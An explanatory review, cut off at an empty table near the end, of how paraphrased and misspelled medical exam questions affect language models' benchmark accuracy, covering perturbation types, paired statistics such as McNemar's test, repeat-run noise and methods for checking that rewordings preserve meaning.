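# Sensitivity of language models to paraphrased and misspelled questions, and what it implies for clinical use

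## What is the difference between rewording a question and misspelling it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Software first splits the text it receives into tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise parts of words, and turns each into a number. The model computes on those numbers rather than on letters. A common word such as "cough" may be a single token, while a rare drug name may take several.

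Researchers often test what language models know about medicine with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The questions are usually multiple choice. The model returns the letter of its chosen option, and a script checks it against the key. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

Three benchmarks recur throughout this literature. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected MedQA's 12,723 English questions from real and practice versions of the US medical licensing exam. Many are long patient stories. One describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, gives his sexual and travel history, vital signs and urine results, and asks for the most likely cause (*Chlamydia trachomatis*, out of four options). MedMCQA has more questions, but they are shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*,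 gathered about 193,000 from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests, averaging about 13 words each. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the third benchmark, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Medical researchers commonly use six of these subjects, which contain 1,089 questions in all by the count of Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*. Even within MMLU, average question length ranges from 11 words in clinical knowledge to about 105 in professional medicine, and one misspelled word is a much larger share of an 11-word question than of a patient story.

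In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tested answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, and found mean scores of 78% on MedQA and 66% on MedMCQA. They consider the older tests of medical recall mostly saturated, with little room for the strongest models to improve. Researchers have therefore turned to whether models still score well when the questions are written differently.

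Benchmark text also has unusually few errors. Pal and colleagues ran a spell checker and the proofreading tool Grammarly over their questions. Patients do not proofread their questions this way, and *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos.

### One question in five versions

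A short clinical question might offer four options: captopril, enalapril, losartan and ramipril. The answer is losartan, because the other three are ACE inhibitors, like lisinopril, and a dry cough is a well-known side effect of that class.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | A 58-year-old man with hypertension began taking lisinopril three weeks ago and has since developed a persistent dry cough. Which drug should replace lisinopril? |
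| Typos | A 58-year-old man with hypertenson began taking lisinopril three weeks ago and has since devleoped a persistant dry cough. Which drug should repplace lisinopril? |
| Synonyms | A 58-year-old man with high blood pressure started taking lisinopril three weeks ago and has since developed a lingering dry cough. Which medication should substitute for lisinopril? |
| Changed sentence structure | Which drug should replace lisinopril in a 58-year-old man with hypertension who began taking it three weeks ago and has since developed a persistent dry cough? |
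| A patient's everyday words | I'm a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure. Three weeks ago I went on lisinopril, and since then I've had a dry cough that won't go away. What should I take instead? |

All four altered versions are perturbations: deliberate changes to a test question, made to see whether the answer changes.

A typo is a slip that inserts, deletes or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. The misspelled version contains one of each. "Repplace" has an extra letter, "hypertenson" is missing one, "persistant" has a wrong one, and "devleoped" has two in the wrong order.

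A paraphrase rewords a question without changing its meaning or its correct answer. The synonym version swaps individual words. The restructured version keeps nearly all the words but rearranges them, and the patient's version does both and also changes the speaker. Linguists use finer categories. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts the changes into morphology, syntax, lexicon, mixtures of lexicon and syntax, discourse, and other changes.

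The hard part of the definition is deciding whether the meaning is unchanged. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, argue that a clinically reliable model should give consistent answers whether a question says "myocardial infarction" or "heart attack", and few would dispute that these mean the same thing. An example from Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, is less clear. In an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, synonym substitution changes the answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A student could probably work that out, but the new phrase is not the name of Maslow's theory. Replacing a technical term with synonyms can therefore make a question harder.

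### Borderline cases

Published labels are a poor guide to what an experiment did, so it is safer to look at the edit itself. Tran's *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 perturbations and puts typos and synonyms in the same "word-level" family. The "typographical" condition in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) swaps characters and then deletes whole words, which can remove content.

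Homophones, words that sound alike, are closest to typos because the writer had the right word in mind but misspelled it. Joshi and colleagues treat them as a separate class, with examples such as "heel" for "heal". A simple spell checker will miss these errors because the result is a correctly spelled word with another meaning.

An abbreviation counts as a paraphrase as long as it has only one meaning in context. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, replaced "patient" with "pt", "blood pressure" with "bp" and "diagnosis" with "dx" in MedQA cases. They cite a study in which abbreviations made up 19% of the words in one collection of clinical notes. But some abbreviations are ambiguous. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and if the answer depends on which is meant, using the abbreviation changes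 the question.

Swapping a drug's brand and generic names (Zestril and lisinopril, for example) is also a paraphrase, but recognizing that they are equivalent takes knowledge of drug names, not just ordinary English. A model may fail simply because it has not learned the brand name. Researchers built the RABBITS dataset to test such swaps. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) draws 3,680 expert-verified product names from it. Cai and colleagues report that the dataset's creators saw scores on MedQA and MedMCQA fall when the names were swapped.

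English written by someone who learned it later in life mixes misspelling with rewording, so a fall in accuracy on it cannot be assigned to either cause. The best early description of such errors comes from Czech. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) drew on essays by non-native writers of Czech and found wrong consonants, capitals and inflections alongside colloquial forms.

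### Changes that test something else

Many robustness tests change more than a question's spelling or wording, though their results are often discussed alongside those of rewording and misspelling tests. Cai and colleagues tested distraction by inserting ten medically irrelevant sentences into each of 512 MedQA cases, which they had converted to free-answer form. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. When they replaced the characters of those sentences with blanks, accuracy was 39.0%, so the drop came from the content of the sentences and not from the extra length.

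Other tests try to mislead the model. *MedFuzz* rewrites MedQA items to exploit assumptions about patients, searching for an edit that tricks the model into a wrong answer. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* adds suggestions and misleading context over several turns, and in the worst condition Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5%. That drop is alarming, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because the model had received new material.

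Another group of edits changes the answer options. Cocchieri and colleagues moved the correct option to a fixed position, removed the option letters or replaced them with Roman numerals, and in one variant replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options". Warner and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected results, particularly for smaller models and Grok 4. These edits test whether models rely on test-taking habits. Some models in the ReMedQA tests scored above 50% with the question hidden, when guessing among four options would yield 25%.

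### Where the tests came from

Systematic work on misspelled input to neural networks goes back at least to machine translation in the 2010s. Belinkov and Bisk swapped two inner letters in each word of four letters or more ("noise" became "nosie"), or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"). They also inserted real human errors. One German-to-English system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 34.2 on clean text to 3.4 with swapped letters, 0.6 with keyboard errors and 10.7 with natural errors. The swap test introduced far more errors than ordinary typing does, yet people can still read such text. Two years later, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported that training on artificial errors recovered 20% to 50% of the quality lost to natural ones.

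The idea of testing misspelling and rewording within one framework draws heavily on *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a test suite modelled on software engineering. Its main tool for this is the invariance test, which changes the input in a way that should not affect the correct output and counts how often the output changes anyway. When two models, BERT and RoBERTa, were tested on whether two questions were duplicates, typos changed their answers in 18.2% and 12.0% of cases. On paraphrased questions, their failure rates were 69.0% and 25.0%.

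It is tempting to read those numbers as an early win for the view that rewording hurts more. They do not support it. The paraphrase test asked whether the model would recognise a question and its rewording as duplicates, so a model could fail by giving the same wrong verdict every time. Ribeiro and colleagues did run an invariance test with synonyms, which is a fairer match for the typo test, and there the rates were 13.1% and 12.7%, close to those for typos. (One of their synonym examples is "organised" for "organized", a single letter apart.)

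An early clinical comparison has the same problem. *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) applied seven character-level and nine word-level edits to medical text and found that the word-level edits reduced the performance of the models of the time more. But the word-level edits included deleting words, scrambling their order and negating sentences, none of which is a paraphrase.

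### Why compare them, and what the comparison is supposed to reveal

Rewording a question changes which words appear or their order, while misspelling it changes only the letters within words. Both changes are usually minor to a human reader, and neither alters the medical content. The distinction is less clear inside a model, because a typo also changes the tokens, but it lets researchers vary familiar wording and correct spelling separately.

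Suppose a model picks losartan for the original question above, and picks it again when four words are misspelled, but chooses ramipril when the patient asks in everyday words. The pharmacology is the same in all three versions. One explanation is shallow generalisation, which means that the model's success depends on familiar wording, here exam phrasing, and does not carry over to the same content in other words. Contamination, where the training data contains test questions or near copies of them, would produce an extreme form of this, because the model could then match a remembered question to its answer.

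Navarro Carranza (2025) writes in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* that paraphrasing shows whether a model has learned the concepts "or simply memorized familiar strings". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that rewording disrupts memorisation, "exposing weaker generalization". Kostić and colleagues compared using synonyms with changing sentence structure, and conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence.

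The claim under examination goes further than these by comparing rewording with typos. A model that fails on reworded questions might be fragile enough to fail on any altered input. If it handles misspelling but still fails on rewording, general fragility seems a less likely explanation and dependence on familiar wording a more likely one. Greater sensitivity to rewording than to typos would then be a sign of shallow generalisation. The argument assumes that rewording reduces accuracy more than misspelling does, on which published studies disagree, and that dependence on familiar wording is the best explanation when it does.

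## How is the difference between the two effects measured?

Whether paraphrasing a question affects a model more than misspelling it depends partly on how the effect is measured. In the same set of answers, typos can lower the model's score more while paraphrases change more of its individual answers. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions without either having made a mistake.

### Four measures

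Suppose a model answers N questions in three versions: as written, with typos, and paraphrased. Call its accuracy on each version A.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | A(original) − A(perturbed) |
| Paraphrase–typo gap | drop under paraphrase − drop under typos |
| Flip rate | number of questions whose answer differs between two versions ÷ N |
| Worst-case accuracy | number of questions answered correctly in every version ÷ N |

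The gap is the drop in score from paraphrasing minus the drop from typos. The original score cancels, leaving A(typos) − A(paraphrases), so the gap compares the two altered versions. It is positive when paraphrasing lowers the score more than typos do.

Each measure leaves something out. An accuracy drop is the share of questions a model newly gets wrong minus the share it newly gets right, so a small drop can hide many changes in both directions. The gap between the two effects has the same weakness, and it is zero both when neither perturbation does any harm and when each lowers accuracy by 20 points. The flip rate includes changes in both directions but does not show whether the answers got better or worse, and a model that always chose option B would have a perfect flip rate of zero. Worst-case accuracy does not show which version of a question caused the failure, and it can only stay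 level or fall as researchers add versions.

Not all published "flip rates" follow the definition above. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical image models, counts a flip when any one of a question's paraphrases changes the model's yes/no answer. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) counts only changes between right and wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with the questions a model first got right and reports how many it gets wrong by majority vote across the paraphrases. These rates are therefore not directly comparable.

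### A worked example

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions. The model answers 900 correctly in their original form.

| | Typos | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Lost (right on the original, wrong when altered) | 40 | 70 |
| Gained (wrong on the original, right when altered) | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy on the altered questions | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy drop | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Questions that change between right and wrong | 5% | 13% |

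Typos look three times as harmful by accuracy, and the paraphrase–typo gap is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0 points. By stability, paraphrases look worse, because they change whether the answer is right on 130 questions and typos do so on only 50. (A real model would probably not gain 60 of the 100 questions it first got wrong. The figure is exaggerated to make the effect easy to see.)

The 5% and 13% are minimum flip rates, because a model can also switch from one wrong option to another. With typos, the model is wrong both times on 90 questions, and if it switched options on all of them, the flip rate would be 14%. With paraphrases, it is wrong both times on 40, so the maximum is 17%. These ranges overlap, so the ranking by stability is uncertain until someone compares the options the model chose each time.

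Worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from the table either, because some of the 40 questions the model loses to typos may also be among the 70 it loses to paraphrases. The model gets 83% of questions right in all three versions if all 40 are, and 79% if none are.

### Is a drop larger than chance?

A one-point drop in accuracy on 1,000 questions could be luck. The standard check is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the questions the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. If a perturbation has no overall effect on accuracy, each of these questions is as likely to be a loss (right to wrong) as a gain (wrong to right). With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), which exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time.

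For typos this gives 30² ÷ 50 = 18.0, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. For paraphrases it gives 10² ÷ 130 = 0.77, and a value at least that large would occur by chance 38% of the time. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it to correct for small counts, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. With this correction the results are 16.8 and 0.62, and the conclusions stay the same.

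Questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times drop out because they carry no information about a difference. Kübler and colleagues show that, for a model that is right about half the time and switches between right and wrong on 10% of questions, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, which makes real effects look like noise.

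They adapted the test to check whether compressing a model makes it worse, and their results include a real case of the problem in the invented example. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B switched between right and wrong answers on 8.7% and 9.0% of about 25,000 questions, rates too similar to distinguish the two versions. The first lost no accuracy, while the second lost 0.79 points, which the test identified as a real decline.

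### Testing the gap itself

In the invented example, typos have a statistically significant effect and paraphrases do not, but this does not establish that typos have the larger effect. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 4.4 points for typos and −1.2 to 3.2 points for paraphrases, so the two drops could be equally large.

A proper test sets the misspelled and paraphrased versions of each question against each other and leaves the original out. It needs the number of questions that the model gets right with typos but wrong when paraphrased, and the number for the reverse. The difference between these has to be 20, because the model gets 870 right in one version and 890 in the other. But the total depends on how far the two perturbations affect the same questions:

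| | Right with typos only | Right when paraphrased only | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 30 | 50 | 5.0 |
| No overlap | 80 | 100 | 2.2 |

The two-point gap is significant with full overlap (p = 0.025) but not with none (p = 0.14). The drops, the numbers of changed questions and the separate test results (18.0 and 0.77) are the same in both cases. Readers therefore can't test the gap if a study publishes only its two drops, without results for each question.

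McNemar's test works for accuracy. For other measures, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did in *Compared to What?* They drew a random sample of questions with replacement, calculated the measure for both perturbations on that sample, and recorded the difference. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the difference varies with the choice of questions.

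They used it to test whether medical models are especially sensitive to a patient's gender. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the gender in 919 MedQA cases, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a single sentence, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias. Likewise, a flip rate for paraphrases means little without a flip rate for another kind of change to the same questions.

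### When accuracy holds steady and answers do not

Models' answers to medical questions can also change without a detectable change in accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models (three that could process images and one that could read only text) multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, first in a standard wording and then in several paraphrases. The researchers could not distinguish any model's change in accuracy from zero, but 8–23% of the answers changed. When they also altered the framing of the prompt, a quarter of the answers changed.

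Rewording a question can change a single patient's diagnosis even when, as here, accuracy alone suggests that paraphrasing is harmless. The paper doesn't describe repeated runs of the unchanged questions, so some of the 8–23% may be variation that would have occurred anyway. Stability is also a limited sign of quality. SlideChat was the most stable of the four models, but in a separate test it scored 74.8% with the slide and 74.4% without it, so its answers hardly depended on the tissue it was supposed to be examining.

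Faghih and colleagues studied the same pattern more broadly, testing 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini, discarded those that failed automatic meaning checks, and compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common answer across all the versions. Average accuracy across the versions was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. But the original answer differed from the most common one on up to 23% of questions. Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, reached 23% on the TruthfulQA benchmark even though its most common answers were as accurate overall as its original ones.

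The 23% needs care because, on the factual benchmarks, the researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A model that answers one wording incorrectly and declines to answer another therefore counts as having changed. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the same small model answered only about 1% correctly but changed category on 22%, so nearly all of those changes must have been between wrong answers and refusals. Stronger models were much steadier on arithmetic word problems, where GPT-4.1's original answer differed from its most common one on 3% of questions. The finding that accuracy can hide instability is solid, but the largest figures come from weak models on questions they mostly can't answer.

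Stability can even change while accuracy stays almost the same. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that after a model for reading chest X-rays was fine-tuned, its flips fell from 23 to 7 out of 158 questions, while its correct answers went from 133 to 130.

### Worst-case scores and ReMedQA

Cocchieri and colleagues use two strict scores in ReMedQA. Each question comes in seven versions: the standard one, five with altered options or instructions, and an open-ended one without options. ReAcc is the share of questions the model gets right in all seven versions, which makes it a worst-case accuracy. ReCon is the share for which the model gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. A model that repeats the same mistake in every version would score well on ReCon, so ReCon is only useful alongside ReAcc.

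| Model | Mean accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-5-mini, the best of the 11 models, answered about 84% of questions correctly in an average version, but answered only 58% correctly in every version. Its ReAcc was 69% on the medical parts of MMLU, 66% on MedQA and 39% on MedMCQA. Models trained for medicine were no more reliable than the general models they were built from.

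A large fall from mean accuracy to ReAcc is partly arithmetic, because ReAcc requires correct answers to all seven versions of a question. If GPT-5-mini's errors fell at random across the versions, it would get all seven right only about 30% of the time (0.844⁷). It actually got all seven right 58% of the time, so its errors cluster on the same difficult questions. The versions also differ in the task they set. Picking the three incorrect options, or recognising that the right answer is missing, is different from picking the correct option. Those two versions and the free-answer version accounted for most of the cases where the result on one version differed from the rest.

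ReMedQA shows that a model can score high on the standard medical benchmarks and still give unreliable answers. However, its question versions include neither paraphrases nor typos, so it cannot measure the difference between their effects.

### Repeated runs of the unchanged question

Language models often give different answers to exactly the same text. One reason is that most systems are designed to choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. But setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can vary with the hardware and with what else the system is processing.

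Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy changed by 0.02 points, but the answers to 1.3% of the questions (about 330) switched between right and wrong. Using different software or hardware raised the share to between 2.4% and 2.8%. They also cite a finding that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, can vary by up to 9 points under changes that should make no difference.

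More capable models also give different answers when the same question is repeated. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered two sets of clinical questions five times under identical conditions. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points, but the share of questions on which all five runs gave the same final answer ranged from 30% to 75%, depending on the benchmark and on how the model received its evidence. These answers can contain several items, so they can differ in more ways than multiple-choice answers. Even so, a flip rate of 25% on paraphrased versions of such questions would not be evidence of sensitivity to wording. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that clinical agents can file materially different orders for the same patient on repeated runs and still receive the same pass or fail verdict.

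As a control, researchers run the unchanged questions several times and measure how often the answers differ. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests ten runs or more. If a model changes its answer on 4% of unaltered questions, then a 5% flip rate under typos indicates almost no effect, while 13% under paraphrases indicates a real one. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models rated how well a robot was carrying out an instruction. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten repeats of the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases.

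Random variation raises every flip rate and lowers every worst-case accuracy. It makes an accuracy drop less precise but doesn't bias it up or down, as long as the researcher keeps all the questions. If a study keeps only the questions that the model first answered correctly, random variation exaggerates the drop. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If the researcher selects the ones it got right and asks them again with the same wording, it will get about 20% wrong, which will look like a 20-point drop.

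Many studies, including that of Faghih and colleagues, use deterministic settings instead of repeated runs. This removes most of the randomness but, as the 1.3% shows, not all of it. The remaining randomness might explain a flip rate of 3%, but 23% is too large. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divide the variation in a model's correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to its wording. They acknowledge that the wording part is an upper bound because they used single runs.

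Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, but not data noise, which comes from having tested one set of questions and not another. Wang (2025), who draws this distinction in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two when models are compared on the same questions, so averaging helps. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing results by question or averaging over runs, but only by 2 to 4 points with both. A two-point gap between the effects of paraphrases and typos on a few hundred medical questions would be hard to detect without pairing and averaging.

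### Several draws of each perturbation

A program that adds typos picks words at random. In the question about the man with a cough, it might misspell "lisinopril", which the answer depends on, or "weeks", which hardly matters. Paraphrases also vary in which words they change. One might keep "dry cough" and another turn it into "a cough that doesn't bring anything up".

Results from a single altered version of each question therefore reflect both the effect of the perturbation and chance variation in which version was generated. This variation partly averages out over 1,000 questions, but with few questions it can determine which effect looks larger. The remedy is to generate several misspelled and several paraphrased versions of every question and average the results. The sample size is still 1,000 questions, because versions of the same question are not independent evidence. A statistical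 test that treats them as independent will make the gap look more certain than it is.

The number of versions also has to be the same for both perturbations. Comparing worst-case accuracy over ten paraphrases with accuracy on one misspelled version would almost automatically make rewording look worse, because each extra version is another chance for the answer to change. If each version had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of ten did so would be 40%. Real versions are not independent, so the increase is smaller, but *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* still found that consistency fell steadily as the number of paraphrases rose from one to five.

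### There is no common unit

The hardest problem is deciding how many typos equal how much rewording. The original question about lisinopril has 24 words. The misspelled version has one typo in each of four words, and the synonym version replaces five words entirely. The version with a changed sentence structure adds only three new words ("in", "who" and "it") but moves most of the sentence around. Counting altered words makes the misspelled and synonym versions look alike and the restructured version look mild, while counting altered letters makes the typos look trivial.

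Counting changed tokens is closer to measuring what the model processes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed a set share of a text's tokens, with up to 50 attempts to hit the target. As that share rose from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether a patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit. When a light edit is compared with a heavy one, a difference in flip rates can therefore come from the amount of text changed rather than the kind of edit.

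Researchers could also match typos and paraphrases in this way, which would be better than not matching them, but equal token counts do not make the two equivalent. A misspelled drug name may break into several unfamiliar fragments, while a synonym may swap one common token for another. Matching also gets harder as edits get larger. When the target was above 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of it. Two versions with matched token counts may still differ in how hard they are for a person to read and how likely they are to come from a patient.

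### Why a curve is better than one point

There is no set amount of misspelling that equals a given amount of rewording, so the sign of the gap can depend on how many typos the researcher adds. Suppose that a set of paraphrases lowers a model's score by 2 points, and that misspelling 2%, 5% and 15% of the words lowers it by 0.5, 1.5 and 4 points. The gap, calculated as the drop from paraphrasing minus the drop from misspelling, is then +1.5, +0.5 or −2.0 points. Three researchers who each tested one of these rates could accurately report that rewording lowers the score much more, slightly more or much less than misspelling does.

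*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models at typo rates of 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%. The Qwen models' scores on a reading test fell from just over 50 to around 45 at the 10% rate. On mathematics, they fell from about 40 to about 27 at the 70% rate. Few people would ever type text with that many typos, so a study that used only the highest rate would not have measured the effect of realistic typing.

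The decline is not always steady. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) placed a typo in every fourth, third or second word of legal exam questions and found that not all of its three models got steadily worse as the typos increased. The sample was small, so some of this may be noise, but it is another reason to test more than one typo rate. Paraphrases also need to be tested at several levels, from light edits to complete rewrites, as Yang and colleagues did with five levels of token change.

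A pair of curves also shows the typo rate at which misspelling lowers accuracy as much as a given set of paraphrases, which is more useful than a single gap. In the invented figures above, that rate is about 7% of words, if the drop grows evenly between the tested rates. This is about one misspelled word in a typical MedMCQA question and about eight in a MedQA patient story. Readers can then judge whether real users misspell that many words. The estimate that 14% of health searches contain typos does not answer this, because it counts searches with any error rather than misspelled words.

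## How can one tell that a reworded clinical question still means the same?

Researchers grade answers to altered questions against the original answer key, so a measured drop in accuracy is valid only if the original answers are still correct. If a rewording changes the correct answer, a model that answers the new question correctly will be marked wrong.

A few such errors can make the comparison misleading. In the invented test above, paraphrasing lowered the score from 900 to 890 out of 1,000. Suppose 20 of the paraphrases changed the correct answer and the model answered all 20 reworded questions correctly. With a corrected key, it would have scored 910, which is 10 more than on the original questions.

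A meaning check is supposed to catch these cases, but it can also be too strict. If it passes only near copies of the original, the test hardly varies the wording and will understate the drop.

### Similarity of embeddings

The check that takes the least effort compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. Software treats the embeddings of the original and reworded questions as directions in space and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide, and a rewording passes if its cosine is above a threshold, such as 0.90.

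These similarity scores follow wording more closely than meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar, and *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns the same of "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that embedding models still had trouble with negation in experiments after fine-tuning on additional examples of it.

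Changing a word or two can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this on short software and clinical instructions by dividing the words that two texts shared by all the words in either. This word overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful full rewrites. Requiring high overlap can therefore reject good paraphrases and keep reversals.

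Frias also audited a guard in a working system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of 56 such instructions. In one of them, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer the drug. That pair scored 0.96, and the guard flagged only pairs that scored below 0.60. Moving the threshold would have helped little, because the changed instructions scored between 0.83 and almost 1, and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. The guard was worst at separating faithful rewrites from those that changed "must" to "should" or altered a quantity.

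Frias used small test sets. When reversals and paraphrases overlapped equally with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 79% to 90% of comparisons, so the results do not show that embeddings ignore meaning altogether. However, ordinary paraphrases and reversals do not overlap equally with the original.

The first version of *PSF-Med*, the test of medical image models, kept paraphrases with a cosine similarity above 0.90. It also had a rule to exclude pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Can X be ruled out?", which need opposite answers. But it allowed rewordings that changed qualifiers such as "significant". If an X-ray shows a trace of fluid, the answer to "Is there an effusion?" is yes, but the answer to "Is there a significant effusion?" may well be no. The first version reported flip rates of 8% to 58%, and a later one, which used a language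 model to filter the paraphrases, reported 3% to 37%. The later version also covered more models and another dataset, so the better filter may explain only part of the fall.

There is older evidence that a lax check can produce most of an apparent weakness. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied two programs that swapped words for synonyms until a text classifier failed. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" had become a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, one program's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of that fall probably came from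 having fewer edits to choose from, but it is still very large. (Alkaeed and colleagues cite this paper as showing that 38% of such edits change the meaning. The 38% is actually the share that introduced grammatical errors.)

### Two-way entailment

A natural language inference model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This suits the problem better than measuring word overlap, because "denies chest pain" contradicts "has chest pain" even though the two phrases share most of their words.

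A test of whether one wording implies the other has to run in both directions. "A man taking lisinopril has a dry cough" implies "A man has a dry cough", but the second doesn't imply the first. A one-way test could therefore pass a rewording that leaves out the drug, even though the answer depends on it.

Inference models also make mistakes. Frias used one instead of the cosine score to tell faithful rewrites from changed ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 on one set of instructions but only 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set was small, and the plausible range for its score runs from 0.36 to 0.71. This is weak evidence against the method in general, but a good reason not to rely on the method alone.

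Simple rules can catch some changes in meaning that these models miss. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a check for mathematics problems that rejects any paraphrase whose numbers differ from the original's. The same rule would catch a changed dose. But it would wrongly reject "0.5 g" as a paraphrase of "500 mg", and it would miss a change from "increase the dose by 5 mg" to "reduce the dose by 5 mg".

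### Language models and clinicians as judges

Researchers can also show both versions to a language model and ask whether they mean the same. They can specify which details must stay the same, such as severity, timing, side of the body and negation. This method is flexible and inexpensive, but the judging model may miss the same changes in meaning as the model that wrote the paraphrase.

A clinician is better placed to see whether a change matters to the diagnosis, but the wording of the question put to the clinician matters. Morris and colleagues recommend asking directly whether the meaning is preserved, because people asked to rate "similarity" may give high marks to two sentences that differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. One clinician also doesn't have time to read tens of thousands of questions.

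### A clinical test that used all three

Alkaeed and colleagues combined entailment, language-model judges and a clinician. They began with 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a set about diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways:

- expanding abbreviations, or introducing them
- turning clinical terms into everyday language, or the reverse
- reordering the sentence, or switching between active and passive
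- reframing the question
- changing the documentation style or the format
- trimming redundant words

The answer options stayed the same. Three inference models compared each rewording with its original, and a rewording passed only if at least two of them gave an entailment probability of 0.85 or more in both directions. GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, a medical model, then assessed the rewordings that passed. One licensed clinician reviewed the same rewordings separately over three weeks without seeing these two models' decisions, then looked again at those the models had rejected.

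| Stage | MedQA | DiagnosisQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
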